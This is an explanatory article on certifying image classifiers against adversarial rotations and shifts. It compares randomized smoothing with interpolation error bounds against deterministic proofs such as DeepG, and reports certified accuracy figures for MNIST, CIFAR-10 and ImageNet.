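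The formula holds because an attacker who rotates the image only shifts the centre of the bell curve. In the worst case, the network is right at every angle up to 38 degrees and wrong at every larger one. A 30-degree shift towards the wrong angles then leaves the correct label with 61% of the votes, and its share falls to 50% only when the shift reaches 38 degrees.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the program estimates it from random samples and uses a lower limit that holds with high probability. The number of samples therefore limits the certified radius. If 50 samples all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.90 with 99.5% confidence, and with σ = 30 degrees the radius can't exceed about 38 degrees. With 200 such samples, the limit is 58 degrees.

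### Why rotations need an error bound

The formula assumes that rotating an image by γ and then by β gives the same result as rotating it once by β + γ. Whole-pixel cyclic shifts combine this way exactly, but rotations and fractional shifts that use bilinear interpolation generally don't. For example, shifting a single bright pixel of value 1 by half a pixel produces two pixels of 0.5. A second half-pixel shift produces 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, whereas one whole-pixel shift would have kept a single pixel of 1. For the same reason, rotating an image by 10 degrees and then back doesn't restore the original.

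In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with another parameter. They count translation, brightness and blur as resolvable. They count rotation and scaling as only differentially resolvable because of interpolation error.

Fischer and colleagues account for this error. They find an upper bound E on the L2 distance between the image rotated twice and the image rotated once, then make the network robust to any pixel change up to size E by smoothing it over pixel noise as well. Each prediction is therefore a vote over angles, and the result for each angle is itself a vote over noisy copies. With 50 angles and 2,500 noisy copies of each, classifying one ImageNet image takes 125,000 runs of the network and about 100 seconds.

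Their versions of the method differ in where E comes from:

- **From the training data:** E covers at least a given share of all pictures, such as 99%. The certificate may be wrong for the rest.
- **From each test picture:** E is smaller, so more pictures pass, but the program needs the original, unturned picture.
- **From the incoming picture:** the program works out every original that could have produced it. If a pixel is 0.9 and one original pixel contributed 60% of it, that original pixel was at least (0.9 − 0.4)/0.6, or 0.83.

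The last version matters most for a system in use, which receives pictures that may already be tilted and has no access to the originals. DeepG and its successors prove that all rotated versions of a known picture get the correct label. These proofs give a reliable estimate of how often the network will be right on similar pictures, but they don't certify any particular new one. Fischer and colleagues certified incoming MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees. The smoothed network was right on 82% of them, and for 81% the program could prove that the label matched the original's. For shifts of up to one pixel, the figures were 75% and 59%.

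They also tested smoothing without an error bound, which is much faster but doesn't guarantee robustness. On ImageNet pictures turned by up to 30 degrees, it raised accuracy under a worst-of-100 attack from 56% to 76%. The attack seems to have chosen its angles to fool the original network, so an attack aimed at the smoothed network could reduce accuracy further.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

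Fischer and colleagues certified 16% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30 degrees, using 200 angles and a separate error bound for each image. They certified 6% using 50 angles and a single error bound for 99% of images. These figures replace those in the conference version of the paper, which were affected by a programming error.

Neither figure is fully proven. Calculating the largest interpolation error over all the attacker's angles took too long on large images, so Fischer and colleagues used the largest error from 10 random angles. They say this formally limits the ImageNet certificates to random attacks such as worst-of-10, although the two methods gave similar errors in their comparisons.

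The network's weakness against noise seems to matter more than image size. The ImageNet network, trained with noise, was only 38% accurate before smoothing. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's photographs into 10 broad classes, the network was 78% accurate, and the method certified 50% of images for rotations of up to 30 degrees.

Li and colleagues certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for the same range with a rigorous error bound. They compute the rotated image at many closely spaced angles and use a Lipschitz constant to bound how far any image in between can be from the nearest computed one. Smoothing over pixel noise then certifies a ball around each computed image, and together the balls cover the whole range. The guarantee is still probabilistic because the smoothing relies on random samples.

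Later work has extended smoothing mainly to other transformations. *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers only resolvable transformations, which exclude rotation, so it does not improve on the earlier rotation result. For ImageNet shifts of up to 56 pixels, a quarter of the image width, the methods it compares reach certified accuracies of 28% to 49%. It claims the best certificates for most of the transformations tested, such as contrast changes combined with shifts.

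### Sound proofs and probable ones

A picture certified by a deterministic method such as Super-DeepG is certain to have no harmful angle in the range, provided the method's reasoning and software are correct. Fischer and colleagues' certificates each hold with 99% confidence, so up to 10 in every 1,000 could be wrong. More samples can make this risk much smaller, but not zero.

The two kinds of guarantee also apply to different classifiers. DeepG certifies the original network, which needs only one run per picture, while smoothing certifies the vote, which takes many runs per picture. Cohen and colleagues, who work on detecting runways for landing aircraft, leave smoothing out of their comparison because they require deterministic guarantees.

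The table sets the largest certified ranges beside the usual attack. The percentages are shares of all test images.

| Dataset | Usual attack | Deterministic proof | High-probability guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30° and 3 pixels together | 30° (98%) or 2 pixels (76%) | 50° (82%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 30° and 3 pixels together | 10° (65%) | 30° (25%) |
| ImageNet | 30° and 24 pixels together | 2°, nearest-pixel copying only | 30° (30%) or 56 pixels (28–49%) |

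Each certified range covers either a rotation or a shift, but an attacker may use both at once. Smoothing is hard to extend to the combination because its formula requires transformations that add up, and rotations combined with shifts don't, since the result depends on which comes first. Super-DeepG would need many more intervals, as intervals of 1 degree and 0.2 pixels would divide the usual MNIST range into 54,000 boxes. At the speed of its shift experiment, each digit would take about 12 minutes and a test on 100 digits 20 hours, or longer if handling three parameters at once slows down each box. That is feasible for MNIST, but Tiny ImageNet already needed intervals 50 times narrower for rotation alone.

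The certified networks are also small, with four layers for the deterministic MNIST result and seven for the Tiny ImageNet result. There is no comparable result here for ResNet-50 or a vision transformer. For those models, the only worst-case rotation figures obtained without random smoothing come from grid searches.

### What the proofs leave out

A certificate covers only the images computed by rotating or shifting one stored photograph and interpolating its pixels. A camera that tilts by 3 degrees captures the scene again, with new sensor noise, perhaps a different exposure, and real scenery in the corners where the computed images are black. Fischer and colleagues mask the corners and blur every image before classifying it, which makes the proof easier, but the certificate then applies only to a system that does the same.

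The formula describes sideways camera movement even less well, because near objects move more than distant ones and no single shift of the whole picture can match that. *DeformRS* (Alfarra et al., 2021) comes closer with a version of smoothing in which every pixel may have its own displacement. It could cover a small difference in movement between a car and the buildings behind it, but not the part of a building that comes into view from behind the car.
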